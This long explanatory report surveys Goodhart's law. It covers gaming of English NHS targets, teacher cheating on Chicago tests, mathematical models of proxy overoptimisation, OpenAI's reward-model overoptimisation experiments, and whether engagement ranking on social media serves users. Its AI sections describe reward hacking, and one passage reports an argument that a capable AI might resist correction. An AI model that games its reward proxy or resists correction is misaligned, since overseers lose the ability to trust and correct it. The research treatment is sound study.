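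England reported large improvements. By March 2003, almost nobody on its waiting lists had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of patients on the lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Waits elsewhere in the UK had generally not improved. In England's emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming in.

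The ambulance figures are the hardest to reconcile with Muller's position. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only about 40%. The government made the 75% standard a key target for star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst service reported nearly 70%. The services had measured their response times for years, but some did little to improve them until the results affected their star ratings.

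Part of that jump was false, given the corrected response times, and nobody knows how much. The services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

Patient surveys provide a partial check on the hospital figures. In 2002–03, most hospital organisations reported seeing 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. The hospitals' figures were about 20 points higher than the patients' in both years, so either the records understated waits or patients overestimated them. But the survey figure rose by eight points, which hospitals could not have achieved by altering their own records.

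LSE, the university where Bevan worked, quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the system succeeded by focusing managers' efforts on waiting times. This is a fair reading of the figures, but focusing effort on waiting times takes it away from something else. Whether the policy was good for patients overall depends on what managers and doctors would otherwise have done.

There is little evidence on whether the targets made other care worse. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care for adults. Patients therefore could not use the stars to judge that kind of care, but the finding does not show that the targets made it worse. The government never systematically audited the data, even though much of it came from the organisations it was rating. Auditors spot-checked 41 of them in 2002 and found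 reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody can say how much of the improvement was genuine, or how much harm elsewhere offset it.

### Test scores in Chicago

In Chicago's public schools before 1996, teachers and parents mainly used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to see how a child was doing, which is the kind of use Muller recommends. The district then began using the scores to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading. A school that failed to improve could lose its entire staff. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up.

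In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on their pupils' behalf. They used two signs of cheating, a sharp rise in a class's scores followed by little gain or a fall the next year, and a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same unlikely answers to a run of questions. The two signs had little connection in most classes, but they often appeared together in the classes with the most suspicious answers. From this excess overlap, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classes each year.

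The true figure is probably higher, because in tests that changed six answers for half the pupils in a class, the method caught the change less than 60% of the time.

Cheating rose after 1996, but only in weaker classes. Jacob and Levitt estimated that in a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points, and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65. These increases are large relative to the overall rate, which was 1.1% on their strictest definition. They found no significant change in classes one standard deviation above average. The district did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during those years, so the threat of replacement seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

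In 2002, the district let researchers retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows how much the classes had improved since 2001. The average reading gain across the district was 14.3 points.

| Classes | Gain on official test | Gain on controlled retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains (39 classes, reading) | 28.8 | 12.6 |
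| Suspicious answers without large gains (20 classes, reading) | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers (17 classes, reading) | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (24 classes, reading or maths) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

More than half of the apparent progress in the most suspicious classes disappeared when the teachers could not interfere. The classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept all their progress in reading, so a high score on a rewarded test can reflect excellent teaching.

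The retest exposed false scores well, but it could not detect diverted effort. A class that had given up music to practise reading would have done well both times. Someone would have had to test the pupils on music to find out what they had lost. Jacob and Levitt cite other research that found that schools under similar pressure moved away from untested material and placed more pupils in special education. They also cite several studies suggesting that such policies can raise achievement.

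False scores can hurt honest teachers as well. Thomas and Uminsky point out that if one teacher inflates a class's scores, the next year's teacher may seem to have made the pupils worse when their scores return to normal, and may even lose her job. Bevan and Hood have a similar worry about health care, where honest managers may start to game the numbers once they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

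### When a target is worth its costs

Muller writes that people will game anything that can be measured and rewarded. This is a reasonable warning, but it leaves open how much gaming there will be and whether the gains outweigh it. Most classes in Chicago showed no sign of serious cheating, and English patients seem to have waited less.

Targets are most likely to be worthwhile when an organisation has badly neglected what they measure. If the teacher in the earlier example spends one hour on tested skills and nine on everything else, the value is only 6. A bonus that moved four of those nine hours to tested skills would raise the value to 10, but moving more would lower it again. England's long waits may have been such a case, since many people had been waiting over a year for treatment. If so, a target that helps at first can become harmful once the worst delays are gone, and waiting times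 alone won't show when that has happened.

The case for a target is also stronger when people with nothing to gain from good results check the data. Chicago teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher had to handle two different tests. Jacob and Levitt think safeguards could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost. Such checks would not stop people from neglecting unmeasured work, so they help most when the target covers most of what matters in the job.

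Muller's advice fits best when the essential part of a job is hard to measure and the people doing it already care about it. Bueno de Mesquita's Boston Review essay gives the example of policing, where CompStat, a system for tracking crime figures, rewards quick results on the crimes it counts. He quotes a police chief who complained, "We're not doing community policing now, we're doing CompStat."

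A number can also have consequences without carrying a reward. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between measures that work like dials, which can be read directly, and measures that work like tin openers, which only show where to look. A high death rate at a hospital may mean poor care or unusually sick patients, so it makes sense to send someone to find out which. The prospect of a visit gives managers a reason to take the number seriously, though they may still be tempted to hide bad results from the inspector. Staff at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where many children died after heart surgery in the 1990s, were distressed by what was happening, and Bevan and Hood think a visit might have uncovered the problem when statistics alone did not.

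## When optimising a proxy destroys what it stood for

In English hospitals and Chicago schools, metrics went wrong because people had something to gain from a higher number. Software that picks the highest-scoring of thousands of posts can produce results just as far from what its designers wanted, without anyone cheating. A team can keep optimising an imperfect proxy if doing so only brings shrinking returns, but it needs to know where to stop if heavy optimisation leaves people worse off than none at all.

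### Four routes to failure

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarise. A feed that ranks posts by predicted comments could suffer from all four.

Regressional Goodhart can occur whenever a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In a feed, the software might predict a 9% chance of a comment on a post when the real chance is 5%, and posts with overestimates like this tend to collect at the top of the ranking.

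In the extremal route, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but stops tracking it beyond that range. Posts with 20 comments may well have better conversations than posts with 2, but most posts with 5,000 comments are fights. A team that set its weights by studying ordinary posts would have had little warning of this.

Causal failures happen when a team changes the proxy directly rather than what it stands for. Interesting posts attract comments, but a bigger comment box brings more comments without making any post more interesting.

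Finally, in the adversarial route, other people learn what the proxy is and exploit it. For example, someone who learns that comments raise a post's ranking can ask followers to type "yes" under a picture of a puppy.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the regressional problem is the easiest to overcome, because statisticians know how to correct for it. The extremal problem is harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt.

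### A score that overstates and still helps

Suppose the value of a post to its readers follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The software can't see the value. It sees only a score:

score = value + error

The error is also standard normal and has no connection with the value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for such cases. When both averages are zero, it is:

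expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

Both variances are 1 here, so on average half of any score is real. The table shows the average result when the software picks the highest score from larger and larger pools.

| Posts to choose from | Top score | True value of that post | Value of the truly best post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
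| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The top score is always about twice the post's true value, and the gap widens as the pool grows. A team that believed the scores would be disappointed every time. But readers still get a better post from a pool of 10,000 than from a pool of 100, so selecting by score is worth doing.

Halving every score would remove the exaggeration without changing the order, but the correction can reorder posts when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a new post scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and an established one scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected values are 1.5 and 2, so the established post should come first.

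### One enormous error

Now suppose the software measures nearly every post perfectly, on a scale from 0 to 10 with all values equally likely. For one post in a thousand, good or bad, a logging bug adds a random amount to the score. These amounts are so large and so varied that the post with the largest addition always ranks first.

| Posts to choose from | Chance that a bugged post wins | Average true value of the winner |
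|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 5.0 |

With 10,000 posts to choose from, the team might as well pick one at random. The measurements are no worse than before, but a larger search is more likely to find the one post with a wildly wrong score.

Mathematicians call errors like these heavy-tailed. As x rises, the chance that a heavy-tailed error X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every t above zero. One example is a power law, where doubling x always divides the chance by the same factor, such as 8. If two independent normal quantities of equal variance have a very large sum, both are probably fairly large, but if the quantities are heavy-tailed, one of them probably accounts for nearly all of the sum.

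El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model this as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the error. They consider only the fraction of options that score highest on M and examine how G behaves as that fraction shrinks. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if M and G are no longer correlated within that group, and a strong one if the correlation turns negative.

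| Goal | Error (independent of the goal) | Effect of choosing more and more strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation fades very slowly |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal improves, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its original average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure becomes an excellent guide |
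| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation turns negative |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a strict rule of thumb from cases where the errors have thick tails. Even if the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.99, narrowing the choice to less than the top 14% on the measure can be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.99 would still leave a useful link between the measure and the goal down to about the top one in 50 billion.

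Whether the rule of thumb holds also depends on how the goal is distributed. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal its own power-law distribution, the trouble began only at about the top one in four million, whereas the rule would have put it at one in 256. A team can therefore learn little from a correlation about how hard it can safely optimise unless it also knows something about the tails of the distributions.

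Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach a similar result for the training of AI models. They write the proxy as U = X + V, where V is the true value and X an independent error. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

average of V, given that U ≥ t → ordinary average of V

as the threshold t rises. The proxy can climb for ever while the true value ends up where it started. If the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit instead.

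### From wasted effort to harm

So far the error has been independent of value, which limits the damage. A good post needs a smaller boost from error than a bad one to reach a given score, so it is at least as likely to reach it. Independent error can therefore cancel everything that selection gained, but it can't make the selected posts worse, on average, than posts in general. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang call further optimisation harmful in these cases, they mean harmful compared with stopping sooner.

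The protection disappears if the size of the error depends on the value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a thicker tail for worse options. The expected value of the goal then falls without limit as the measure rises. A feed might resemble this case if it predicted the response to sober news reports fairly accurately but occasionally overrated inflammatory rumours by a huge amount. Rumours would then get most of the highest scores.

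Optimising a proxy can fail even when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value is standard normal, and error is normal with a variance of 4 when value lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The score is right on average at every level of value. But extreme scores come almost entirely from mediocre options, because only those have errors, so the expected value of the top-scoring option goes back to zero.

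El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The test for choosing an algorithm used the user's correct initial tastes but too low an estimate of how quickly they would shift. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between test score and true satisfaction was 0.8, which would satisfy many teams. The algorithm with the highest test score delivered 986 units of satisfaction, while the best algorithm delivered 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about practice. It does show how a test on fixed data can miss a change that the algorithm itself causes.

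### Leaving something out of the proxy

A proxy can also fail without any random error, because it covers only some of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about such proxies. Their model makes four main assumptions:

1. People care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
2. The attributes compete for a limited resource, so at the limit, raising one means lowering another.
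3. The software keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be.
4. Nobody changes the proxy along the way.

If the software settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were not, the software could lower it further and use the freed resource to raise the proxy.

The final state isn't necessarily bad, since the gains might outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the condition, roughly, that no attribute can go to an extreme while overall utility stays above a given level. When this condition holds, optimisation will end with utility below any chosen level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also show that this isn't guaranteed without the condition.

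Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents scarce attention and screen space. The feed starts with revenue and quality at 1 and the other two at 7. The proxy counts only revenue and quality, and the software raises both equally.

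| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Everyone gains at first, because the feed started with too little of what the proxy counts. Utility then falls and ends below where it began. Gaining the last 0.1 points of proxy lowers utility by 1.9 points. The teacher who moved nearly all her hours to tested skills was in the same position, except that she kept one hour for everything else.

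The second assumption is the one to check in each case. A feed has one top slot, so revenue and diversity probably do compete for it. But if captions for deaf users take nothing away from clicks, optimising for clicks would not remove them merely because the proxy omits them. The fourth assumption also matters, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better, at least in theory, by changing the proxy at regular intervals as conditions change.

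A proxy can also fail by counting too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a small reward for an intermediate stage. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 points, but the next chance comes about 100 steps later, so the average is about 1 point per step. If the proxy's only error is to give 5 points, a twentieth of the goal's value, for each step spent at the intermediate stage, software that maximises the average will stay there for ever and never reach the goal.

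### Including everything at the wrong rates

When a proxy omits an attribute that people care about, the obvious remedy is to add it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a proxy is safe once it responds to every such attribute. This proxy rises whenever one attribute improves and no other gets worse, but it may trade attributes against each other at the wrong rate.

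An AI agent that runs a restaurant might aim both to serve many meals and to satisfy its customers. With a fixed budget, it can cook many cheap meals or fewer good ones. Optimisation will take it to the frontier, where it cannot improve one attribute without giving up some of the other. It could end up almost anywhere on that frontier, including where it serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. For any point on the frontier that people dislike, there is a proxy that responds to every attribute and still leads there.

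The damage depends on how wrong the proxy's weights are. Suppose the squares of two attributes, a and b, can add up to at most 100. People's true utility is 2a + b, and the proxy is a + 2b. The best possible utility is 22.4, and fully optimising the proxy gives 17.9, a loss of one fifth. Utility would fall close to 10, the lowest value on this frontier, only if the proxy put almost no weight on a. A feed team unsure whether a comment should have a weight of 2 or 4 probably has the milder problem.

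Cross and colleagues have a more alarming result for proxies that engineers test for accuracy. Suppose a proxy passes if it agrees with human values to within 1% in 99.9% of situations. In their model, where the possible states of the world form a bounded continuum, some proxy will pass and still give its highest score to the worst state. They construct it by adding a very thin spike to the score at that state. They admit that this is not a natural function, and they showed only that such proxies exist and did not estimate how often training would produce one. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat average accuracy as proof of safety.

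### How much a safe proxy would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put a lower limit on the information that a safe proxy would need. They consider an AI agent that understands its environment and pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. For comparison, they use an agent that knows nothing and acts more or less at random. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. They call the capable agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which they set no higher than the ignorant agent's performance. The limit has the form:

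information in the proxy ≥ K ÷ p

K grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out one acceptable outcome. p is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about a single chosen outcome, where that outcome is the most attainable one. Any single good outcome will usually be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives. If one outcome in 1,024 is acceptable, picking one out takes about 10 bits. If p is one in a million, the limit is several million bits.

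That is about the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are far larger. They suggest that for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

The result also assumes that a designer who knows how good one outcome is can infer nothing about any other, but someone who objects to one abusive post, for example, will probably object to the next. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the proxy would still need a prohibitive amount of information, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If an agent could usually reach some outcome in a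 group, the proxy would need fewer groups and much less information.

Their more useful result for designers is about how strongly to optimise. They add a penalty that keeps the agent's behaviour close to that of a harmless, ignorant agent. If some of the best ignorant strategies sometimes turn out better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation that does better than the ignorant agent. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", shows that a right amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it.

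*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance where more optimisation starts to do harm, because developers can't describe mathematically how a trained system's objective differs from what they intended. The paper therefore calls for a limit on how far companies optimise general-purpose AI. Developers could still find the turning point by careful steps, as a doctor does when raising a dose. Maier and colleagues answer that a capable system might resist correction once it has passed that point, so the damage could be irreversible. This argument is much stronger for an autonomous agent than for a feed, whose owner can usually change the ranking weights the next day.

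### The reward-model experiments

The best-known measurement of such a turning point is a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, which used GPT-3 models. Companies that train AI assistants on people's preferences often train them to score highly on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. To see when this stops helping, researchers would have to ask people to judge a great many answers, which is expensive.

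Gao and colleagues got round this by replacing the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), whose "gold" score they treated as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons to serve as proxies.

They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n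 is 1,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold scores fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the curve then bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks when d equals α ÷ 2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come when picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

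Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

If the proxy's errors had been normal and independent of the answer's quality, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy, as it does in the example of posts with normal errors. The decline must have had another cause, such as errors with heavier tails or errors that depended on the answer's quality.

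The study's main weakness is its artificial gold score. The study shows how the scores of small networks diverge from those of a larger network of the same kind, but people might disagree with both. If the gold model shared the proxies' bias towards long or flattering answers, the study would not reveal that fault.

Later work has made the decline look less specific to this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in 2024 with methods that use no separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

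Kwa and colleagues raised doubts about the usual safeguard, the KL penalty. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² in the original model. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. If training raised that to once in a hundred, the average reward would rise by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Raising the frequency of rewards above 100,000 to once in 10,000 answers would add as much with a divergence of about 0.001. If the reward followed a standard normal distribution instead, the first change would require a divergence of about 5,000. So when the reward has heavy tails, a model can get a very high proxy reward while staying very close to the original, even if its answers are no better.

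Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and searched for text with unusually high scores. Most results suggested light tails, though the scores that one model gave to random text were ambiguous. Light-tailed, independent errors would not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true quality, but they also think OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

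### What a team can check

A designer can test several of these assumptions on a real system. A feed team, for example, knows how many posts its software chooses from. To find out whether two goods compete, the team can raise the weight on comments for a random group of users and see whether they get news from fewer sources. It is harder to tell whether the proxy omits something important, because the team can only look for attributes it has thought of.

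Tails are difficult to check with ordinary audits. If reviewers examine 3,000 random posts and find none that are badly overrated, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one post in 1,000 is. But in the earlier table, when one post in 1,000 was bugged, the software picked a bugged post 63% of the time if it had 1,000 to choose from, so reviewers should look mainly at the posts with the highest scores. If those posts are better than ones with slightly lower scores, the proxy still tracks quality at that level.

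The most direct way to test whether optimising a proxy has gone too far would be to vary the strength of optimisation. A team could show randomly chosen groups of users the top posts from 10, 100 or 1,000 candidates, all ranked by the same score, and show another group posts chosen at random. It would then compare how well the posts served each group, using a measure that the ranking doesn't optimise. If the benefit levelled off as the number of candidates grew, the extra optimisation would be wasted. If the benefit fell, the team would have optimised too far, and if it fell below that of the random group, optimisation would be doing harm.

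The test would have to run for months, since people's tastes may shift. It would also have to cover whole communities, because publishers write for the feed that most of their readers see and would hardly react to a small experimental group. The results would still apply only to the strengths of optimisation the team had tried. Gao and colleagues could predict the effects of stronger optimisation because they had a gold score to fit their curve to. A feed team would first have to decide what to accept as evidence that users are better off.

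## Whether engagement tracks what users want

Most platforms use behaviour as their evidence of what is good for users. If people click on a post, comment on it or linger over it, engineers assume they wanted to see it, and the software shows them more posts like it. Economists call this inference revealed preference because it treats people's choices as a guide to what they want. It works well for routine purchases, such as the bread someone buys every week, but less well when people regret what they did, such as staying on their phone until one in the morning when they wish they had gone to bed.

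### The case for watching what people do

User behaviour is easy to record in large quantities. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) followed 9,386 social media users for up to six months in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, using a browser extension that logged 84 million likes, shares and other actions. Their three rounds of surveys brought in about 26,000 responses, fewer than 4,000 of them in the last round. A company that relied on surveys alone would have no answer from most users about most posts.

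Behaviour can also be harder to fake than opinion. Anyone can say in a survey that they love long documentaries, but watching one takes an hour. This advantage is greatest for actions that require time, effort or money. A like requires almost none of these, so people can ask their followers for likes or buy them from strangers.

The third argument is that people use feeds more when software ranks the posts by predicted engagement. The largest public test of this was on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election.

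### The chronological feeds of 2020

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a sample of consenting users from the default algorithm to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over the three-month study, these users spent much less time on the platforms and did less while there. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that the average participant who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time a day than the average monthly user in the United States, while the average participant with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the group that kept the algorithm.

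Some of that time went to competitors. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. These increases don't show whether people still wanted to be entertained and went where the ranking was better, as a defender of engagement would say, or had a habit and found another way to satisfy it, as a critic would say.

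The chronological feed had mixed effects on the quality of what people saw. On both platforms, it showed them more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, whose share on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds. But Facebook users also saw fewer uncivil posts, and the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%.

Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that a chronological feed is not a reasonable alternative, because people like its content less, see more untrustworthy posts and leave. It also mentions that such a feed doesn't penalize people who post constantly to get attention. Facebook's default feed, by contrast, combined predicted engagement with corrections for known abuses, so the experiment can't show how a feed ranked by engagement alone would have done.

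Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on the issues, or in affective polarization, which is dislike of people who support the other party. Other experiments from the same election had similar results:

- *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.
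- Princeton SPIA (2023) describes a test that removed reshared posts for about 23,000 Facebook users. They clicked less and saw less untrustworthy content, but they also knew less about the news, and their political attitudes stayed the same.
- *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports a cut of about 70% in posts from untrustworthy sources, again with no measurable effects. The average user had seen few such posts to begin with.

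These results describe the feeds of 2020, which have changed since. They are strong evidence that altering one person's feed for a few months did little to change that person's politics. They are weaker evidence of whether the algorithm gave people what they wanted, because judging that requires knowing whether the extra fifth of their time was well spent.

### The impulsive and the reflective self

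*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The well-meaning host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl, which makes matters worse because the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

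Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees a series of items. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user continues to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay in the app. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the impulsive self may keep them there. They count only the reflective self's benefit as the user's real benefit.

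The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second phase, only the impulsive self keeps the user there. It adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the two phases together gives:

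items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and the company gradually shifts to items that are harder to stop looking at.

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items per session | Considered benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
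| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Sessions triple in length while the user's benefit falls to zero. An engineer who could see only the middle column would think each change was an improvement until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero benefit. They think this may explain why some people who announce they are deleting their accounts were among the heaviest users.

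Now suppose the company improves its content instead. It leaves p at 0 and raises q to 0.8, so that the reflective self stays interested for longer. Sessions again last 5 items on average, but the benefit is now 10. The company can't tell from session length alone whether users got a benefit of 1 or 10.

Engagement can also be a good guide up to a point. Suppose items with more pull are somewhat more valuable, so that v = 3 + 2p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens sessions from 2 items to 3 and raises the benefit from 4 to 5. Raising p further to 0.75 lengthens sessions to 5 items, but the benefit falls back to 4. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall when they trained language models on a proxy.

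The company in the model wants only to make users happy, but it fails because it mistakes what they do for what they want. A real company that sells advertising has another reason to want long sessions.

The reflective self may be wrong too. A person who resolves to read about pensions but spends a happy evening watching dog videos may undervalue the videos. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self is right, though they cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and sometimes happier. They also assume that users can estimate how much good a visit will do them.

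If that assumption holds, retention has an advantage over session length. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so someone who keeps coming back expects at least some benefit. But retention doesn't show how much benefit they expect. In the table, the user with a benefit of 1 returns just as readily as the user with a benefit of 4. And if someone opens the app by reflex while waiting for a lift, even the visit isn't evidence of a considered choice.

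### What Twitter users said about their tweets

One way to find out whether real feeds exploit this gap is to ask people about the posts the software chose for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predictions of about ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for two minutes.

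For each participant, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in the ranked timeline and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The newest tweets were a baseline that let them separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of people's own choices to follow angry or partisan accounts. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Milli and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not search for a striking result afterwards and present it as one they had expected.

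The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the ranked timeline also expressed more hostility towards the other political side (+0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (−0.17). After reading ranked tweets, people felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that a company that wants people to come back would leave them happier and calmer. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed.

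These are averages, and the ratings for the two timelines overlap a lot. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked timeline would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. A ranked political tweet would be more welcome than a chronological one about 45% of the time, so many people did like the political tweets the algorithm chose.

Still, the result for political tweets is a problem for anyone who trusts revealed preference. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, but its choice of political tweets didn't match what users said they wanted. For tweets as a whole it did match, though only narrowly, so the algorithm was probably choosing fairly well on other subjects.

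Milli and colleagues also built each person a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked timeline. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all of the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked timeline. Ranking by stated preference might therefore show people more of what they already agree with.

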